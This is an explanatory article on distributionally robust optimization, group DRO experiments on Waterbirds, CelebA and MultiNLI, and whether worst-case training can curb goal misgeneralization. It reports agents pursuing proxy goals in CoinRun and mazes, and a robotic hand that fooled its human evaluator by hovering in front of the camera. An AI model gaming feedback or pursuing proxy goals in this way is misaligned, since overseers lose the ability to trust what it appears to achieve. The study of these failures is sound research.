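# Distributionally Robust Optimization as a Way to Keep AI Systems Aligned Under Distribution Shift

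## Distribution shift, goal misgeneralization and the case for worst-case training

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of making decisions or training machine-learning models when the exact probability distribution of the data is unknown. It chooses the option that performs best under the worst distribution in a specified set, whereas ordinary methods choose the one that performs best on average under a single assumed distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the approach to statistics, operations research and control theory.

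AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. One worry in the field is that a system might pursue the goal its designers intended while its surroundings resemble its training, but pursue a different goal once they change. DRO is a possible remedy. Most of the evidence for it comes from classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories and have no goals in any ordinary sense, so its relevance to this worry needs an argument.

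### Ordinary training and spurious correlations

A distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations in a model's training and those the model meets in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define it as an inequality between two probability distributions. In slightly simplified notation:

$$P_{\text{source}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{target}}(X,Y).$$

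Here $X$ is the input, such as a photograph, and $Y$ is the label to predict. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where the model is deployed. Their example is a classifier that learns to recognize chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to recognize them in paintings. People do this easily, but the classifier loses accuracy.

Ordinary training makes no provision for such a change. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it minimizes the average loss over the training data:

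$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The model is $f$, the number of examples is $n$, and $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for the gap between the model's answer $f(x_i)$ and the correct label $y_i$. If the training sample resembles the data the model meets in deployment, a low average loss in training should mean a low average loss in deployment. If it doesn't, the loss in deployment could be high even when the training average is low. Averaging also lets a model neglect rare kinds of example within the training set, since a kind that makes up one percent of the data carries one percent of the weight.

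This is how spurious correlations get into a model. A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in most training data but has no reliable connection with it. In the standard example, cows stand on green grass in many image collections, so grass predicts the label "cow" very well in those images but fails as a predictor when a cow is photographed on a beach.

The training objective can determine which features a model relies on. Take a hypothetical training set in which the background matches the label in 95% of images (cows on grass, other animals elsewhere) and doesn't in the other 5%. A model that uses only the grass gets every image of the first kind right and every image of the second kind wrong, for an average error of 5%. A model that uses the animal's shape, which is harder to recognize, gets 8% of each kind wrong. ERM would select the grass model because its average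 error is lower, while minimizing error on the worse of the two kinds would select the shape model, since its worst error is 8% rather than 100%.

Designers who knew the target distribution would have a simpler repair. They could multiply each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in the target domain to its probability in the source domain, a technique called importance reweighting, and the weighted average would be an unbiased estimate of the loss in the target domain. Usually they don't know the target distribution. DRO asks for less, namely a set of distributions that might plausibly occur. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, it minimizes

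$$\sup_{q\in Q}\hat{R}_q(f),$$

the largest average loss under any distribution $q$ in the set $Q$. ("Sup", for supremum, is the maximum, extended to sets that have no single worst member.) $Q$ is the uncertainty set, which other authors call the ambiguity set or the perturbation set. Different choices of $Q$ give different DRO methods, and the choice does much of the work: protection covers the distributions that somebody thought to include.

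### The agent that ran past the coin

Relying on a spurious correlation makes a classifier give wrong labels, and the analogous mistake can leave an agent with the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of the level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy (a rule for choosing actions) toward higher reward, and then moved the coin to random accessible spots. The agent could still get past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the far end.

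They call this failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. "Move right" was a proxy goal, an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended one during training. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, because pursuing the proxy there gives a worse result as judged by the intended goal. The training levels included none.

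Goal misgeneralization differs from loss of competence, in which an agent's skills fail after a shift and it walks into an enemy or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's behavior in the new environment. One is that the policy is an agent optimizing some reward function, and the other is that it is a "device", which optimizes nothing in particular. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if the observed behavior is more probable on average under the agent explanation, but the intended reward is low. The researchers computed these probabilities explicitly only in a small gridworld. For CoinRun, they hypothesized a goal that fitted the behavior. Other goals, such as heading for tall walls, could also have explained it, but further experiments favored "move right".

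They think an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal is probably more dangerous than an inept one that causes accidents, because the capable agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

Raw scores can hide the problem, because an agent on its way to the end of a level sometimes bumps into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a remedy for the same failure, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and better avoidance of monsters and lava could plausibly explain the small gap. Langosco and colleagues controlled for accidental contact by measuring how often their agent would have run through an invisible coin. The agent missed the real coin slightly less often than this measurement implied, so it may not have been wholly indifferent to coins.

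When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin, and more randomization helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A maze task required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. They trained with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that aims to maximize average reward, so these results leave open whether a worst-case objective would have done more with the same data.

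### Where DRO enters the alignment literature

A broad survey of alignment research, first released in 2023, connects these two strands. It organizes the field around four aims (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) and devotes a full chapter to learning under distribution shift. The chapter starts from the possibility that a system's goals match human intent in training but not in deployment. It argues that the generalization of objectives matters more for alignment than the generalization of capabilities, because a system that pursues a harmful goal is more worrying than one that is incompetent at pursuing any goal.

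The survey presents spurious correlation, such as a classifier relying on grass to recognize cows, as a "simplistic example" of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues are more careful. They grant that the two problems can resemble each other, since in both a model does well in training by relying on something that later fails. But they add that in supervised learning (training on labeled examples) it is hard to separate a failure of goals from a failure of capabilities. It barely makes sense to ask whether a classifier that misses a cow on the beach has lost the ability to see cows or was "looking for" grass all along. The survey's own definition is inconsistent on this point. In one sentence the system's capabilities fail to generalize, and in the next the system competently pursues an unwanted goal.

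The paper then divides the remedies into those that expand the training data, such as randomizing the coin, and those that change the training algorithm. DRO is in the second group, among methods that combine several training distributions in one objective. Another of these methods, invariant risk minimization, looks for a predictor that performs well in every training environment, on the theory that such a predictor is more likely to rely on causes than on coincidences. A third, risk extrapolation, pushes the losses in the different training domains toward equality to prepare the model for domains somewhat beyond them.

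For DRO the survey gives this formula:

$$r^{\mathrm{OOD}}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{D}} r_e(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each $e$ is one domain, and the uncertainty set $\mathcal{D}$ contains all the domains under consideration. The risk $r_e(\theta)$ is the model's expected loss on data from domain $e$. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution". The left-hand side is the model's loss in its worst domain, and training searches for the $\theta$ that minimizes it.

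According to the survey, the uncertainty set in DRO includes mixtures of the training domains as well as the domains themselves. Including mixtures does not change the worst case, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its component domains and so cannot exceed the largest of them. A model's expected loss on any new mixture of the training domains is therefore no higher than its expected loss on the worst of those domains, but this guarantee does not extend to new kinds of domain.

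The passage claims little beyond this. It says "we expect" the model to find the relationship that holds across the training distributions. That is a reasonable hope when a spurious feature fails in at least one domain, because a model that relies on the feature has a higher loss there. But the formula ranks models by their losses, regardless of which features produce them, so a model could in principle score well in every domain by using a different shortcut in each. The hope is also not specific to DRO. A few paragraphs earlier, the text says much the same of ERM, but warns that ERM can generalize badly when training and target data differ a lot. It also warns that naive DRO can give disappointing results in overparameterized networks (those with more parameters than they need to fit the training data), which need stronger regularization, meaning constraints that discourage overfitting.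 The passage reports no experiment on goals.

A later version of the survey changes only the citations in the DRO paragraph, but it adds a paragraph on large language models. According to this new paragraph, reinforcement learning often finds shortcuts to high reward and neglects difficult examples, and newer methods seek consistent performance across groups of data. This brings the idea closer to current systems, but consistent performance still concerns how well a model does its tasks, and the addition contains no test of what the model pursues.

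The chapter also describes a second problem, auto-induced distribution shift, in which a system changes the distribution of its own data through its behavior. A recommender system, for example, can alter its users' tastes and so end up with a different population from the one it learned from. The worst-case formula doesn't capture this because it holds $\mathcal{D}$ fixed while $\theta$ varies, whereas here the data depend on what the system does. Designers could try to include the distributions a system might cause, but they would have to foresee them.

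### From features to goals

The case for DRO as an alignment method rests on the inference that if DRO reduces classifiers' reliance on spurious features, it also helps a system keep the intended goal. The analogy is somewhat plausible because a proxy goal predicts reward roughly as grass predicts the label "cow". Each fits most of the training data but fails on the exceptions, and a worst-case objective gives those exceptions full weight.

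Suppose 2 in 100 CoinRun training levels have the coin away from the end, and a policy that ignores the coin loses some reward in each of them. That loss has a weight of 2% in the overall average. If the displaced-coin levels form their own domain, the worst-case objective gives the loss a weight of 100%, so the penalty for following the proxy is fifty times as large. In the actual experiment, 2% was enough for ordinary training, which suggests that DRO would help most where situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy are rarer still, or where the proxy is as persistent as going to the corner was in the maze.

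If no training level distinguishes the coin-seeking policy from the right-moving policy, DRO has nothing to upweight, because the two policies earn the same reward in every level and therefore under every mixture of levels. Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues illustrates this. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training mazes were equally consistent with a goal of reaching lines and a goal of reaching yellow objects, so the agent could not have learned which one the designers intended from any reweighting of those mazes.

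Human feedback raises a harder version of the same difficulty. The alignment survey contrasts a system that optimizes for what people really want with one that optimizes for their thumbs-up. In its example, a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp a ball used parallax in front of the camera to look as if it had, and the human evaluator took this for success. Training did include a situation that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, but the feedback there rewarded the proxy. A worst-case objective computed from the same feedback would not have penalized this behavior.

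Even with good feedback and many situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, an agent may score low on a level only because the level is hard. Training that focuses on the lowest scores can then concentrate on levels where no policy does well, without correcting the agent's pursuit of the proxy. Later tests of worst-case training on agents' goals have therefore had to compare the agent's result in each situation with the best result achievable there.

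## How group DRO trains a model for its worst group

DRO can use almost any uncertainty set, and the early ones were very broad. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so such a set always includes some implausible ones. Later researchers used all distributions within some distance of the training data, and could shrink the set by reducing that distance.

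Distance-based sets can fail to make a classifier more robust. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) considers sets bounded by an f-divergence, a common type of measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It proves that when each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, minimizing the worst-case error over such a set leads to the same classifier as minimizing the ordinary training error, provided the worst-case error is below 100%. The worst distribution in the set puts as much weight as the distance allows on the examples the classifier gets wrong, and that amount depends on how common the errors are, not on which examples they are. So a classifier that gets 5% of images wrong, all of them cows at the beach, has a lower worst-case error than one that gets 8% of every kind of image wrong.

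Group DRO avoids this by reweighting whole groups of examples together. Earlier work had proposed the idea, and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it work for large neural networks. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They treat the training distribution as a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the uncertainty set contains every other mixture of the same groups:

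$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g=1\Big\}.$$

Since no mixture can have a higher loss than its worst component, the worst case is always a single group. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the same objective to medical data, with one group for each combination of tests that doctors ordered.

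Suppose that 95% of the training data belongs to a majority group in which a shortcut works, and 5% to a minority group in which it fails. A model could follow either of two rules:

| Rule | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.195 | 2.0 |
| Intended | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.305 | 0.4 |

ERM picks the shortcut because it has the lower average loss, 0.195 compared with 0.305 for the intended rule. Group DRO picks the intended rule because its worst-group loss is 0.4, compared with 2.0 for the shortcut. ERM would switch to the intended rule only if the minority made up more than a ninth of the data. Group DRO would pick that rule at any minority share, even when that means a higher average loss on the training mix.

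### The algorithm and its guarantee

Sagawa and colleagues assume that every training example comes with a group label. The model doesn't receive this label as an input, so it can make predictions later without one. Finding the worst group exactly would mean recomputing every group's loss after each small change to the model. The algorithm instead keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats four steps:

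1. Choose a group $g$ uniformly at random and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the parameters to reduce the loss on the example, with a step in proportion to the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

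The constants $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the parameters change. With $\eta_q=0.1$, equal starting weights and a model that follows the shortcut rule above, a minority example with a loss of 2.0 multiplies the minority weight by $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 after step 3. A majority example with a loss of 0.1 multiplies the majority weight by only 1.01. If the losses stayed the same, ten draws from each group would raise the minority weight to about 0.87. Minority examples would then have almost seven times the influence of majority examples. In ordinary training, the majority would have nineteen times the influence of the minority. As the model moves toward the intended rule, the two losses get closer and the weights change more slowly.

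An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and their main improvement was to update the group weights gradually. Training with gradual updates took less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Gradual updates can still fail if $\eta_q$ is too large. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that on small datasets the weights can then collapse onto a single hard group, and adds a penalty that pulls them back toward equal values.

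The algorithm comes with a convergence guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the difference between two worst-group losses: that of the model whose parameters are the average over $T$ steps, and the lowest that any allowed model could achieve. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\left(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m\right)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the steepness of the loss and the loss itself. Four times as many steps halve the bound. But the proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the parameters, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. That holds for many linear models but not for deep networks, so the guarantee covers none of the networks in the paper's main experiments.

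Later papers improved the bound for the convex case. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) reduced its dependence on the number of groups, $m$, and derived a limit on how fast any algorithm can be. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found problems in the earlier paper's analysis of its faster algorithm, but reached nearly the same limit another way. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy now grows roughly with $m$, rather than with $m^2$ as in the original bound. This matters for hundreds of groups, but much less for the four or six in the main experiments.

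### Three datasets with a known shortcut

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a known shortcut. They made the first, Waterbirds, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, because 95% of waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model has to tell whether a person is blond, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. The shortcut is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because crowdworkers often used one when writing contradictions.

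Each combination of label and shortcut feature is a group. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the group sizes for the two image datasets. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives them for MultiNLI and still uses all three benchmarks.

| Dataset | Training examples | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Landbirds: 3,498 on land, 184 on water. Waterbirds: 1,057 on water, 56 on land |
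| CelebA | 162,770 | Not blond: 71,629 women, 66,874 men. Blond: 22,880 women, 1,387 men |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Without negation: 67,376 entailed, 66,630 neutral, 57,498 contradictory. With negation: 1,521 entailed, 1,992 neutral, 11,158 contradictory |

The researchers took ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, both already trained on large general datasets, and trained them further on each task. They reported average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

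### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

With standard settings and long training, the ERM models got at least 99.9% of the examples right even in their worst training group. On new data, their average accuracy was high, but their worst-group accuracy was much lower: 97.3% versus 60.0% on Waterbirds, 94.8% versus 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% versus 65.7% on MultiNLI.

Group DRO can't do much about such a model. Its loss is close to zero on every training example, and therefore on every group, so it is already near-optimal by both the average-loss and worst-group objectives. The failure comes from the generalization gap, the difference between a group's loss on new data and its training loss. A large network can memorize 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognize others, and the group DRO objective doesn't penalize this because it contains only the training loss.

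Under these conditions, unregularized DRO raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, with no loss of average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA and rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues write that DRO brought no improvement in worst-group test accuracy, but this doesn't match their Waterbirds result.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues later proved a strong version of the negative result. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, every update moves the parameters along some combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent and training uses squared error, the updates can reach only one set of parameters that fits every example. Any reweighting that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at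 those parameters, whatever its weights. In a demonstration on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues extended the theorem to very wide neural networks, but it assumes unlimited training time. The Waterbirds result doesn't contradict it, since Sagawa and colleagues trained a network of ordinary width for 300 passes through the data.

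### Regularization

The remedy was to keep the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. One way is an L2 penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to discourage large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from the ResNet50 default of 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another way is early stopping. They trained the image models for one pass instead of the standard 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and the text model for 3 passes instead of 20. A model constrained in these ways has to make some errors on the training data, and the choice between minimizing average loss and worst-group loss then affects where those errors fall.

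| Test accuracy (%) | Average, ERM | Average, DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
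| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Some of these comparisons overstate DRO's advantage. With a strong L2 penalty, DRO beat ERM by 63 points on the worst Waterbirds group, but the penalty had made ERM far worse. Compared with the standard ERM model, DRO's gain was still large, at about 25 points on Waterbirds and 46 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty did not help, and the whole improvement came from early stopping.

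Under the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM classified 40.4% of its worst group correctly in training and 37.8% in testing, while DRO classified 93.4% and 86.7% correctly. Regularization kept test accuracy fairly close to training accuracy in every group, so DRO's higher training accuracy on the worst group carried over to testing.

The right amount of regularization depends on the dataset. Zhai and colleagues proved that if the penalty is too weak to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, a very wide network ends up close to an ordinary ERM model. A penalty can also be too strong. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022), group DRO failed on CelebA at $\lambda=1$, the value that had worked on Waterbirds.

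Even a strong penalty didn't close the generalization gap equally for all groups. In the Waterbirds DRO model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing in the smallest group and by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size to the objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat L_g$ is the group's training loss, $n_g$ is its number of examples and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. The small group therefore counts as the worst until its training loss is well below the large group's. The same term would not affect training in ERM, because it would only add a constant to the average loss.

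The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose less, from 86.7% to 87.8%. The formula is a rule of thumb based on how theoretical error bounds usually depend on sample size. At $C=4$, the adjustment overcompensated on Waterbirds, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

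### Is the worst-case objective necessary?

A much simpler method is to give minority groups more weight from the start and keep the weights fixed. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with this kind of importance weighting, which they call upweighting. They upweighted by drawing training examples from each group equally often, which amounts to weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency. For each method, they tried several penalty strengths and stopping times (and, for DRO, several values of $C$) and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which are held-out examples used to choose settings.

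| Test accuracy (%) | Average: ERM | Average: upweighting | Average: DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the two image tasks, upweighting alone achieved more than 85% of DRO's gain over ERM. DRO's remaining advantage was 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, and neither difference is very reliable. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men, so 5.6 points amount to ten photographs. Later work, including *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), continued to compare DRO with simpler methods.

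The MultiNLI results are the best evidence for the worst-case objective itself. Upweighting did slightly worse than ERM, while DRO improved on ERM by 11.3 points. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. Weights based on group size don't reflect how easy each group is to fit, whereas DRO lowers a group's relative weight once its loss is small.

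Better fixed weights might have done as well as DRO, though, and the paper examines whether such weights always exist. If the loss is convex and some technical conditions hold, the DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting of the groups, but finding that weighting is as hard as solving the DRO problem. Without convexity, there may be no such weights, and the paper gives a counterexample with two data points. A simplified version has three candidate models. One has a loss of 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, another has the reverse, and the third has 0.6 on both. DRO chooses the third. But for any fixed weights, one of the first two has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so minimizing a weighted average never selects the third. Fixed weights can therefore fail for non-convex models such as neural networks, but the example doesn't show that this happened on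 MultiNLI, where the researchers tried only one weighting scheme.

DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM, but its average accuracy was lower by 3.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely the rare groups are to become common once the model is deployed, and on how much harm errors in them would do.

The experiments also needed group labels both for training and for choosing the settings. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a balanced validation set, with 133 waterbirds on land compared with 56 in the training set. All three methods used it, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but the researchers expected tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested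 several correction methods on small datasets whose validation data had the same strong shortcut as the training data. One was a version of group DRO that they applied to already trained models. The validation data had so few minority examples that choosing models and settings became unreliable.

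## What happens when the groups are wrong, unknown or incomplete

Group DRO can move weight between groups but not within them, so it corrects a shortcut only if the grouping separates the examples where the shortcut works from those where it fails. Somebody has to supply that grouping, and Sagawa and colleagues could because they already knew the shortcuts in their three datasets.

### Wrong groups

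To test how exact the groups need to be, Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA hair-color experiment without the gender labels. They replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four distractors (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). These five attributes and the hair label gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy, still measured on the four original groups, was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the exact groups and 37.8% using ERM.

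A different partition of the same dataset removed almost all the benefit. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, got 86.1% from group DRO with the exact groups, but only 42.9% with two badly chosen ones. ERM got 40.1%. The two groups had these contents:

| Training images | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired men | 65,487 | 1,387 |
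| Dark-haired women | 22,880 | 48,749 |
| Blond men | 0 | 1,387 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 0 |

Blond men are the group on which ERM performs poorly. Few men wear lipstick, so the 64-group partition puts nearly all blond men into groups of blond people without lipstick, and the algorithm can give those groups as much weight as necessary. In the two-group partition, blond men share a group with 48,749 dark-haired women. Even if the algorithm puts all its weight on that group, blond men receive only 2.7% of the total. The distractors do less harm because the algorithm can reassemble a split group by weighting its parts. Their main drawback is that smaller groups are easier to memorize.

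Zhou and colleagues also give a small example in which no weighting helps. Let the shortcut $S$ and the label $Y$ each be 0 or 1, with both values of $S$ equally common in each of two groups. In the first group, $Y$ is always 1 when $S=1$ and is 1 half the time when $S=0$. In the second, $Y$ is 1 half the time when $S=1$ and never when $S=0$. If the first group has weight $w$, then

$$P(Y{=}1\mid S{=}1)-P(Y{=}1\mid S{=}0)=\frac{1+w}{2}-\frac{w}{2}=\frac12.$$

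Shifting weight to the second group weakens the link between $S=1$ and $Y=1$ but strengthens the link between $S=0$ and $Y=0$ by the same amount, so the weight cancels out.

The researchers designed the CelebA partition to cause this conflict, but more natural partitions failed too. In a collection of tweets labeled hateful, abusive, spam or normal, a model can use a tweet's dialect as a shortcut for predicting its label. With one group for each combination of dialect and label, group DRO reached 56.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.3% for ERM. It reached only 35.2% with one group per dialect and 32.8% with eight groups from a clustering algorithm.

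Their remedy reweights both the groups and the individual examples within each group. It reached 82.9% on CelebA with the bad partition and 48.4% on the tweets with dialect groups. But they chose its settings using worst-group accuracy on validation data with the exact groups, so the method still relied on someone knowing the shortcut.

### Searching for unknown groups

If nobody knows the shortcut, a second network can look for it. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (2022), in *AGRO*, train a "grouper" that gives each example a probability of belonging to each of several groups. With $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters and $\phi$ for the grouper's, the objective is

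$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ R(\theta,\phi),$$

where $R$ is the worst-group loss under the grouper's current assignment. The two networks take turns. First the classifier trains to reduce the loss on the worst groups, then the grouper changes the assignment to make that loss as high as it can.

The grouper takes as input each example's label, two internal representations of the example from neural networks, and the predictions of ordinary classifiers. These predictions come from classifiers trained on other parts of the dataset, because a large classifier makes almost no errors on its own training data.

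A search like this works only if shortcuts cause most of the ordinary classifiers' errors, and if examples on which the same shortcut fails share something the grouper can detect. Otherwise the grouper just collects high-loss examples. The training data must also contain some of these failures. From a random start, the grouper can put every example into one group, which turns the method back into ERM. Paranjape and colleagues avoid this by starting from clusters of similar examples and errors.

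On MultiNLI, AGRO raised accuracy on the known negation group from 75.8% to 82.3%, close to the 84.2% that group DRO reached with human-defined groups. The gap was larger for blond men in CelebA, where AGRO raised accuracy from 39.6% to 69.2%, while group DRO with the known groups reached 86.8%.

The same experiments also tested human-defined groups that were correct but incomplete. MultiNLI has a second shortcut, word overlap, because sentences that share many words often entail each other. On the group where this shortcut fails, group DRO with the negation groups got 43.1% accuracy, slightly below ERM's 45.5%, while AGRO got 51.8%. On CelebA, by contrast, grouping by gender also raised accuracy on blond people with eyeglasses from 53.8% to 82.7%, which Paranjape and colleagues attribute to overlap between the groups.

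A cruder choice of groups can also work better than searching for groups. In a dataset of online comments with far fewer toxic than non-toxic ones, AGRO scored 66.2% on toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Using the two labels as the groups scored 78.4%, probably because the main problem was a shortage of toxic examples.

Paranjape and colleagues also showed annotators four examples from a group and asked which of two further examples belonged with them. The annotators were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one group, words such as "only" and "solely" were linked with the neutral label, which suggests that the search can find shortcuts nobody had listed.

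### Outliers and wrong labels

An example can have a high loss either because a shortcut fails on it or because its label is wrong. Suppose a training set has 980 easy images, ten genuine exceptions to a shortcut and ten mislabeled images. ERM gives the mislabeled images 1% of the weight, while a method that trains on the 2% of images with the highest losses gives them half the weight. As the model learns the genuine exceptions, their losses fall, but the mislabeled images keep their high losses unless the model memorizes them.

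*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend within two years. The researchers used two versions of DRO that need no group labels and upweight high-loss examples. Both were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples that an ERM model fitted worst, and repeated this until 1,000 of the original 5,049 were gone. After that, both versions of DRO trained stably and did well. This alone doesn't prove that wrong labels were the problem, because the removed examples could have included correctly labelled but difficult cases. The researchers got better evidence by flipping 20% of the remaining labels, which hurt ERM only slightly but made both versions of DRO much worse.

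Their method, DORO, ignores the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. On CelebA, it raised the worst-group accuracy of one version of DRO from 66.4% to 72.2% and its average accuracy from 82.8% to 92.9%. The other version's worst-group accuracy hardly changed (67.8% to 68.3%).

Choosing $\varepsilon$ is difficult. On CelebA the best value was 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues conjecture is close to the dataset's share of noisy examples. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. If the conjecture is right, noise is more than half as common as the group that DRO is supposed to help, and a somewhat larger $\varepsilon$ risks discarding blond men along with the errors. Worst-group accuracy did fall at larger values. The researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose $\varepsilon$, and none of the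 methods they tried for choosing a model without such labels was satisfactory.

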